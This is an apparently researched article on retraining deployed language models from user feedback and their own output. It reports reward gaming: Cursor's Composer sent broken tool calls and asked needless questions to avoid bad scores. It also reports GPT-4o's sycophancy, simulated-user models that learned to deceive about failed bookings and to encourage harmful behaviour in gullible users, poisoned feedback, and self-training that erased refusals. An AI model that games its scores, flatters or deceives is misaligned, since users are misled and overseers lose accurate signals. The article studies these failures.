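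The published algorithm uses failed runs for the instructions but never for the weight update. The adapter can therefore learn to make the better of the acceptable runs more likely, but it learns nothing from tasks that the agent always fails.

Each run also carries the version number of the instructions in force at the time. When new instructions arrive, MetaClaw deletes all runs with older numbers from the training store, because their scores describe how the agent behaved without the new instructions. If the agent overwrote a file before the backup rule existed, for example, training on that low score would adjust the weights to correct a fault that the rule has already corrected. But failed runs never enter the store, so in practice MetaClaw deletes runs that went acceptably.

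This could stop weight training altogether. Suppose that five failures trigger new instructions and that training needs 32 stored runs. If a fifth of all runs fail, about 20 acceptable runs accumulate before the fifth failure, and MetaClaw then deletes them. With F failures per set of new instructions, B runs per training session and a failure rate p, the store fills up in time, on average, only if

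F(1 − p)/p ≥ B, or p ≤ F/(F + B)

With these invented numbers, p must be below about 13.5%. An agent that fails more often would rarely have its weights trained, even though it needs training most.

Xia and colleagues tested the model Kimi-K2.5 on two series of simulated workdays. They measured completion as the share of file tasks whose output passed every check.

| Condition | Accuracy, 30 days | Completion, 30 days | Accuracy, 14 days | Completion, 14 days |
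|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Written instructions | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Instructions and weight training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

On the 30-day part, written instructions improved accuracy but didn't increase the number of files the agent got completely right. That number rose only when the agent's weights were also trained. No condition used weight training alone, so the results don't show whether the instructions were still necessary after weight training.

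The full system also did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions than the version with instructions only. Xia and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards file work during training. The drop occurred after only five days of training, and on a type of question that the benchmark contained.

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and caution that the gains may not carry over to real use. The simulation also makes errors unusually easy to find. In the 30-day part, the agent receives the checker's verdict on its answer after every question, whereas a real user would often say nothing.

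None of the reported results measures safety. The "robustness" score in a further test, on an automated research system, combined completed stages, retries and rounds of revision. MetaClaw also uses a language model to shorten OpenClaw's standing instructions to under 2,000 tokens during long sessions. The model is instructed to keep the safety rules, but Xia and colleagues report no test of whether the agent still follows them afterwards.

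### When old data stops being useful

Stored data can become outdated even if the prompt stays the same. When the shop shortens its return period, old answers that staff marked as correct become wrong. After an adapter swap, the logs also contain answers that the current model would no longer give. This affects scores and pairs based on the model's own answers, but matters little for answers written by people, which stay correct until the facts change.

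A grader can also become outdated. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, explains that a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings, is first trained on answers from an early version of the assistant. As the assistant improves, its answers resemble those examples less, and the predicted ratings become unreliable. Developers therefore collect human ratings of the newer answers and retrain both the reward model and the assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this about once a week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), so frequent retraining on fresh feedback predates today's adapter services.

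A team that wants to know which of its data is still valid should record, for each conversation, the date and the versions of the adapter, prompt, policy documents and grader.

Deleting old data is wasteful when errors are scarce. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, keep runs and reuse them for a limited number of updates to a LoRA adapter, which their system then hot-swaps. To allow for a run's age, they compare how probable each word is now with how probable it was when the system stored the run:

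ρ = current probability / stored probability

In two of the three training methods, a run stops raising the probability of a rewarded word once ρ exceeds 1.2. If the word's probability has risen from 50% to 65%, ρ is 1.3, so the old run has no further effect on it.

The test used an 8-billion-parameter model that had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to trick it into breaking them. The attacker learned from each attempt, and a program judged the answers. Without adaptation, the model followed its rules in 27.2% of cases. The table shows the results after training on 100 scenarios, with different limits on how many updates a run could remain in storage.

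| Training method | 1 update | 5 updates | 25 updates | 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 31.2% | 35.8% | 43.9% | collapsed |
| Scores and written feedback | 45.3% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 75.2% |

Reusing earlier runs helped a great deal, but the scores-only method failed when the runs were too old. The method with written feedback worked better on old runs. Its feedback resembles the hints in OpenClaw-RL, but the version of the model that receives it changes only slowly, which gives training a steadier target. The right age limit therefore depends on the training method, and a team that changes methods has to find the limit again.

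Fallah and colleagues also tried putting the feedback into the prompt instead of training on it, and the model did no better than without adaptation, at 24.1%. This is consistent with MetaClaw's gains from written instructions, because those were short rules, while this prompt contained raw records of earlier attacks. The training data and test scenarios were all attacks, so the experiment didn't measure whether the model also became suspicious of harmless requests.

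### Malicious feedback and private data

People can give misleading feedback on purpose, and building the error set from complaints increases their influence. Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month and 2% lead to a complaint. If 100 conversations come from people who want to corrupt the assistant, and all 100 lead to complaints, they make up 0.1% of the conversations but 5% of the error set.

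Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay based its replies on its interactions with users, some of whom deliberately fed it abuse. It began posting offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The company's head of research said that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Developers who retrain adapters on user feedback also have to tell useful feedback from sabotage, although Tay was not a modern language model with adapters.

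Wang and colleagues say poisoned feedback is an unsolved problem for OpenClaw-RL and call for stronger filtering. Airbnb used a language model to filter out examples with unreliable labels, which removed 34.5% of the examples before training the model that writes replies. The citation score was 0.131 with the filter and 0.112 without it, while helpfulness hardly changed. But that filter only had to catch careless mistakes by employees, who weren't trying to get past it. To guard against poisoned feedback from customers, the shop can limit how many examples come from one account, check claims against its own records and have staff approve any correction that would change a policy.

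Private data needs a separate filter because conversations with a support assistant are full of names, addresses and order details, and an adapter trained on them may reveal one customer's details to another. NVIDIA's team had to remove personal information, and company rules restricted storing complete questions and answers. These measures protected employees but made it harder to find out why an answer had failed.

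The shop has to remove such details before training, since it can't reliably delete a single fact from an adapter afterwards. It also needs to record which conversations it used to train each adapter, in case a customer later asks it to erase one. The safest response to such a request is to retrain those adapters without that conversation, along with any later adapters that started from their weights.

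## Learning from users' reactions

To correct an answer, a person or program has to decide what the right answer was. A company can skip that step and train on users' reactions, such as whether they keep the model's work, press thumbs-up or send an annoyed reply. Reactions cost almost nothing to collect and arrive quickly, which suits frequent retraining. But a model can also get better reactions by flattering users, misleading them or avoiding work they might criticise.

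### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first used live reactions to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and it learned from which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. In March 2026 the company described a similar method for Composer, a larger model that writes and changes code on request. Cursor retrains the whole model, but a team that swaps adapters would need much the same steps.

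Software in the editor records what the programmer does after each answer, and Cursor's servers turn these records into scores. Each cycle takes five hours and uses billions of tokens. After training, the team runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has got much worse. The short cycle keeps nearly all the data on-policy, but Jackson and colleagues still call the signal noisy. They warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

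Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and answers arrived 10.3% faster. They give no base rates or sample sizes. If the change in kept edits is relative and users had kept 80% before, they would now keep 81.8%. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence of whether the code itself got better.

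### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad scores. Composer has to call a tool in a fixed format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to send an invalid call on tasks that it would probably fail, so the failure never counted against it.

Discarded examples have no direct effect on the weights, so training probably taught the model to make broken calls indirectly. On hard tasks, most valid calls likely led to failure, so training made them less probable. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, broken calls became more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

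The other trick was to ask a question instead of editing. Part of Composer's score came from its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it, while a question scores 0. If there is a 40% chance that the user will keep the edit, its expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a question scores better. A question is sometimes the better choice because the request is unclear, but under this rule a question about a clear request also scores 0, and nothing stops the model from asking more and more unnecessary questions. Composer's rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the scoring.

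The online shop could easily make the same mistake. If its ratings exclude conversations that go to human staff, the assistant can raise its average rating by handing over every difficult customer.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to scoring can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain in live training, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. They add that if the score truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

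That last step is true but doesn't help much, because both tricks worked where the score failed to capture what users wanted. Needless questions probably annoyed users, but their annoyance didn't stop the trend, and Cursor's staff had to find it and change the score.

Some evidence supports Cursor's use of real sessions for training. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn a better score there. Training on real sessions removes that difference. Programmers can also run the code they receive, and they have good reason to delete an edit that doesn't work.

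The claim therefore seems right for faults that users notice soon. A programmer may keep an edit with a security hole for years, and training will count the edit as a success. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a finished result. That would make it harder for Composer to score well by putting off the work, but Cursor would also take longer to discover new faults.

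### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who ask a chatbot for advice often get no clear sign that the answer was bad, as programmers do when a program fails. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

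According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a training score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary training score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

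OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented ones can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer has a primary score of 0.8 and a user score of 0.4, while a flattering one has scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Once the weight of user ratings passes about 29%, training favours the flattering answer, even though the frank answer still has the higher primary score.

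It is less clear how much people prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers from competing models, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% among paid crowdworkers, and 52% in a collection designed to represent diverse values. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap between wins for more and less agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena grew to 23.4 percentage points, while in the diverse collection the less agreeable answers won slightly more often.

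Even a modest preference can add up over many rounds. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are agreeable. In each round, the team samples two answers to every question, keeps the one that users prefer and trains the next version to match the kept answers. If an agreeable answer beats a frank one 59% of the time, the new share is

p' = p² + 2 × 0.59 × p(1 − p)

The share rises from 50% to 54.5% after one round and 87% after ten. Real training also uses other scores, which can limit this rise, as OpenAI's primary score apparently did.

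OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of its release tests checked for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, so whatever behaviour the new training score had encouraged was likely to do well in them. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the figures and released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) calls this the biggest mistake of the episode.

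By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company then announced that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a release even if the measurements looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early and describe known limitations in its release notes.

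In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people regret following bad advice, though some people stay satisfied with flattery for a long time. OpenAI also promised more personalisation, such as a choice of personalities, which could conflict with the aim of reducing sycophancy. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A profile differs from a personality that the user chooses, but OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases.

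### Simulated users and learned manipulation

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice once everyone had the model. In November 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues) had already shown that training on ratings could produce behavior that was worse and harder to detect. The experiments mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the tests.

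In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with KTO, a method that uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs of answers. The new version then produced the conversations for the next round.

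| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for something harmful, such as gambling or violence | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
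| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and recommends keeping a close eye on the inventory. Nobody had shown the model such answers. Its early answers varied at random, the slightly more indulgent ones got better ratings, and KTO reinforced them. Training had similar effects on the Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion weights.

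Realistically, not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward this, so the researchers ran a version in which only some users did. They gave these "gameable" users background notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when gameable users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple inequality explains why so few users are enough. Let g be the rating the model gains by encouraging harm when the user is gameable, and l the rating it loses when the user isn't. If a share q of users are gameable and the model can't tell who they are, encouraging harm pays only if

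qg > (1 − q)l

With q = 0.02, g must be more than 49 times l. If the model can recognise gameable users, any gain is enough.

In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the clues to which ones. When the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster than when notes described the gameable users as gullible. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on how the conversation went, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others. A company could therefore still have this problem after removing every mention of vulnerability from its user profiles.

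Williams and colleagues expect that adapters for individual users would probably make the problem worse, although they didn't test any. A shared model has to learn to distinguish gameable users from others, whose ratings still reward good advice. If a gameable user's adapter is trained only on their own ratings, q is 1 and no other ratings counteract theirs.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

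Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing two public safety datasets into every round of training, but it fell only a little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. A model can presumably do well on both the safety data and user feedback by refusing the kinds of request in the safety data while still telling a gullible gambler to keep going.

They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale. Another variant used the removed answers as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly best.

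In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Customers would soon discover a false booking, but they may never realise that the assistant talked them out of a trip because its tool was broken.

The results for therapy and politics are more worrying in one respect, because the model learned to give harmful answers even though the filter recognised and removed most of them. It learned this from borderline examples that the filter had classified as harmless. A team can therefore check every training example and still end up with a model that does things no approved example showed.

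Standard benchmarks often missed the harm too. Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on existing measures of sycophancy and toxic language, and many scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Mixing in safety data improved some scores, so a team that relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that the remedy had worked, although the model remained harmful in therapy conversations.

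Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Before encouraging something harmful, it almost always argued that this was good for the user. A judge that read answers to questions like those in training could detect the open encouragement but often missed the steering.

These experiments show what effects training on ratings can have, but they don't measure how often those effects occur. The simulated booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both features are unrealistic. They point out that testing this on real people would be expensive and, for some of the settings, ethically difficult.

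### Ratings from real users

Meta has published the most detailed results from real users, and the problems were milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on heart reactions to messages in Meta's chatbot. Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers first trained a smaller model to predict hearts. They combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety, weighted at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

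| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when a conversation is ending pleasantly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Per million messages, the strongest version received about 280 more hearts and said "bye" about 20,800 more times. Safety scores also fell in both trained versions, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one.

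Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users actually gave, but Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts. A measure that is reliable for comparing models can stop being reliable once a model trains on it, and a team that uses the same score for training and for release decisions won't notice the change.

A second Meta project trained 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, again updating whole models. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. Engagement is a doubtful measure of alignment, since a character that people find hard to stop talking to would also increase it.

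Version 12 was the exception. Meta trained mainly on scores from models that predict which answer paid annotators would prefer. By the score for user conversations, version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%. By the score for internal conversations, it won only 43.7%. Engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats an unusually large win or a disagreement between the two scores as a warning, and aims for a win rate of around 60%. Using paid annotators therefore doesn't remove the risk of training too hard on an imperfect score.

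Nie and colleagues also tried to predict thumbs-up ratings, but judged the predictions unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to reward the final answer and skip the rating when the model asked a clarifying question, so the predictor scored long answers above such questions. Han and colleagues saw the same bias in models trained on hearts, which asked about half as many follow-up questions. Cursor had the opposite problem, because its score encouraged needless questions. Nie's predictor also responded to polite endings, the type of conversation and the user's earlier mood, none of which shows whether the latest answer was good.

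Some habits came from the conversations. In one test, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before scoring, so using them couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. In a system that trains on its own logs, those messages may come from earlier versions of the model, so each round can strengthen a habit even when the scoring doesn't reward it. Meta now cleans the conversations as well as checking the scores.

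### Using reactions without chasing them

Meta still uses predicted thumbs-up ratings, but gives them a smaller role. The model writes several answers to each question, and the predictions help determine which become examples for supervised fine-tuning. This limits how far one round can shift the model towards answers with high predicted ratings, though the shifts could still accumulate over many rounds.

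Han and colleagues suggest, as future work, counting predicted hearts only for answers that are already helpful. Similarly, the shop could count a customer's rating only when the refund followed its policy. High satisfaction could then no longer make up for breaking a rule, as it can in a weighted sum. This approach would need a reliable check, and the model in the booking experiment found a way around its filter.

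Written complaints contain more information than ratings. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. An 8-billion-parameter model fixed 78% of the errors when it saw simulated user feedback and 43% when it didn't. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were 53% with feedback and 26% without. The results from real conversations are less reliable, because human annotators often disagreed with the model that checked the fixes.

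Filtering such data with another model could discard the most useful examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem. A strong judge model preferred that answer in 34% of cases when a large model had written both answers, and in 54% when a small model had. Corrections are most valuable when they contain information a model couldn't work out for itself, but a model is also likely to misjudge them in those cases.

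These experiments put the feedback in the prompt and did not change the weights. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead trains on users' next messages, much as OpenClaw-RL does with its hints. After training on real conversations, the models followed instructions better on standard benchmarks and kept their other skills, but such benchmarks could easily miss behaviour aimed at a few users.

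Companies could also learn from people who never rate or complain. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers. Using this data raised the accuracy of predicting which answers the workers preferred from 55% to 64%. Such signals would cover far more conversations than thumbs ratings, though few customers would let a shop track their eyes through a webcam. The signals also measure what people like, so they don't remove the incentive to flatter.

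A team also has to decide whose wishes a reaction represents. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the complaint is reasonable, but the next person who asks may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest might belong in a user's stored preferences, but it shouldn't go into an adapter that every customer shares.

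Even feedback that looks general may be false. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that ordinary users can make a model give everyone incorrect information by submitting a small amount of malicious feedback. The shop should therefore use reactions mainly to find conversations for its staff to read.

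## Training on text the model wrote itself

A deployed model's logs contain its own answers as well as users' reactions to them, so a team that trains on those logs trains each new adapter partly on text that earlier adapters wrote. The team may also have the model write examples specifically for training, because examples written by staff are expensive.

### Model collapse in the simplest case

Suppose a model is just a normal distribution. Draw 100 samples from it and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then draw 100 samples from the new distribution, fit again, and so on.

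Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average a little too small, by a factor of

1 − 1/100 = 0.99

After 100 rounds, the average variance across runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average. The textbook correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the average at 100%, but the median still falls to about 36%.

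The mean also drifts, and after 100 rounds its root-mean-square distance from the starting point is 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The last curve is usually narrow and centered on the wrong value, even though every fit was correct for its data.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits them with introducing the concept of model collapse. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), their main finding was that the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare cases, disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies how fast this happens, using 100 samples per generation for both normal distributions and yes-or-no outcomes.

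The yes-or-no version is closer to a language model. Suppose the shop's assistant offers to repair a faulty item, instead of taking it back, in 1% of its answers. The chance that 100 sampled answers contain no such offer is 0.99^100, again 37%. A model that matches those answers exactly will never offer a repair, so no later sample can bring the option back. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the end of this process, when a single token has all the probability. A token that starts with 10% of the probability has a 10% chance of ending up with all of it, whether or not it is right.

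### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the error stays bounded if developers keep the real data and add the generated data to it. They showed this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. Let T be the number of examples per round and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. With independent, normally distributed features, the first model, trained on real data, has an expected error of

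c = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

on top of the unavoidable noise. If each later model trains only on labels generated by the one before, every round adds the same error again, and after n rounds the total is

E = cn

If each round instead adds its generated examples to everything collected so far, the total is

E = c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < cπ²/6 ≈ 1.64c

The new examples in round n make up only 1/n of the data, so their noise moves the weights 1/n as far. Squaring that gives the 1/n² in the sum.

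The table shows the error as a multiple of c. The last column is for comparison and assumes the team collects fresh real labels every round.

| Rounds | Generated data replaces the old | Generated data joins the old | Real data joins the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the original data prevents the error from growing without limit, but adding generated data doesn't improve the model. After 100 rounds, the model has a hundred times as much data as at the start and is somewhat worse. This may explain why two surveys appear to disagree. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that numerous studies found a bounded error when developers keep the original data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data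 can cause collapse. Both can be right if "collapse" in the second survey means that a model ends up worse than it would have been with real data, not that it keeps getting worse without limit.

### Checking what the model wrote

Generated data can help if a verifier filters it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), again on linear regression, retraining on unfiltered generated data diverged. When a good verifier selected the data, retraining avoided collapse and moved towards the knowledge encoded in the verifier.

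The verifier brings in information from outside the loop, so its mistakes also determine what the model converges to. If the shop's checking program still uses an outdated return period of 30 days, an assistant trained on the answers it approves will settle on 30 days, however many rounds the team runs.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reviews evidence from beyond toy problems that training on the verified part of a generated dataset can work much better than training on unverified data. In some settings, it also works better than training on the full human-written dataset.

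### When adapter rounds can collapse

Collapse can still happen when the base model is frozen. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* points out that the mathematics also covers repeated fine-tuning of a model first trained on real data. But the pure sampling effect is tiny at the scale of most services. With 5,000 examples a round instead of 100, the bell curve loses only about 1% of its expected variance in a year of weekly rounds. Most teams also get new questions from customers every day, and their staff write some of the answers.

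A model narrows faster if a team trains it on only the highest-scoring of its own answers, or on answers generated at a low temperature, a setting that makes the most probable words even more likely. If either practice removes 5% of the remaining variance each week, about 7% is left after a year.

Collapse is therefore a realistic worry for a team that trains mostly on the assistant's own unedited answers, throws away older data and favours typical answers. It is much less of a worry when staff write corrections for the assistant's errors. Starting each round from an empty adapter helps only if the training data is also fresh, because the new adapter can learn the same narrow habits from the old one's answers.

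A model retrained on its own text loses the ability to handle rare cases first. If one customer in 10,000 asks about returning a gift after the buyer has died, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 random conversations contain no such question. The average score on a release test would hardly change if the assistant could no longer answer it. The team needs a separate test set of unusual questions, and should also watch whether the assistant's answers to different customers become more alike.

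### SEAL: a model that writes its own training notes

A model can usefully write its own training data when the content comes from an outside source. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at MIT that does this. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, and SEAL trains a LoRA adapter on both. The model then has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

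The model also learns to write better notes. In each round, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, write five sets of notes on each of 50 passages. They trained three separate adapters on each set, kept the set that led to the best answers for each passage, and then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 50 sets they had kept. A round took 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two high-end processors.

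The table shows the share of correct answers after two such rounds, first for adapters trained on a single passage and then for one trained on 200 passages together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's first notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's improved notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

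The small model's improved notes did slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But part of the gain may come from writing more. Before any reinforcement learning, the small model reached 49.3% on single passages when asked for a long list of implications. The best version, which rewrote the passage in several ways, improved from 49.4% to 55.6% with reinforcement learning.

In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose and 100% with the best settings designed by people. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that this kind of training could solve.

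Models trained with SEAL forget earlier material, though. Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on eight passages, one after another, and retested it on all the earlier ones each time. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse completely. The researchers did nothing to prevent forgetting, so this result is a baseline, and better methods may do well. But eight updates is only about two months of weekly retraining, and the test covered only facts from the passages, not whether the model still refused harmful requests.

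SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it learns to take notes on. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions while the passage is still in its context. The model would then supply both the training data and the test, and nothing in the procedure would catch a fact the model had misread.

### Self-training and lost refusals

Some methods use no outside text and rely entirely on a checker. In Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them. A program runs the code to check each solution, and the model is trained on the results by reinforcement learning. This works well for programming and mathematics. A 7-billion-weight model specialised in code improved from 19.9% to 31.7% on a standard programming test.

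*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested how the same training affected safety by comparing four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. Scores on HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench, which contain 400, 300 and over 21,000 harmful requests respectively, are the share of answers that were safe. The score on RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious software, is the share of requests that the model clearly refused.

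| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell. Some of the drops on the two smaller collections could be due to chance, since a score based on 400 requests has a sampling error of about 2.4 points. The drops on SALAD-Bench are far too large to be due to chance. On RedCode-Gen, refusals by the smaller Coder model fell from 50 of the 160 requests to one.

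The two models labelled "Base" had no safety training to lose, because Qwen releases these versions before teaching them to follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Some of their "safe" answers were probably too muddled to be harmful, and a model that gets better at everything will also get better at harmful tasks. Greater capability can't explain the RedCode-Gen results, because that benchmark doesn't count a muddled answer as a refusal. Shao and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model that did have safety training, and it too behaved less safely after training on planning tasks set in environments generated by a language model.

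To track the decline, the researchers ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7-billion-weight models for 200 training steps, repeating the HarmBench test every 10 steps. Safety trended downwards through the run, with no sudden drop. This is the study's closest test of drift over many rounds, although the training was continuous and did not use a chain of separate adapters.

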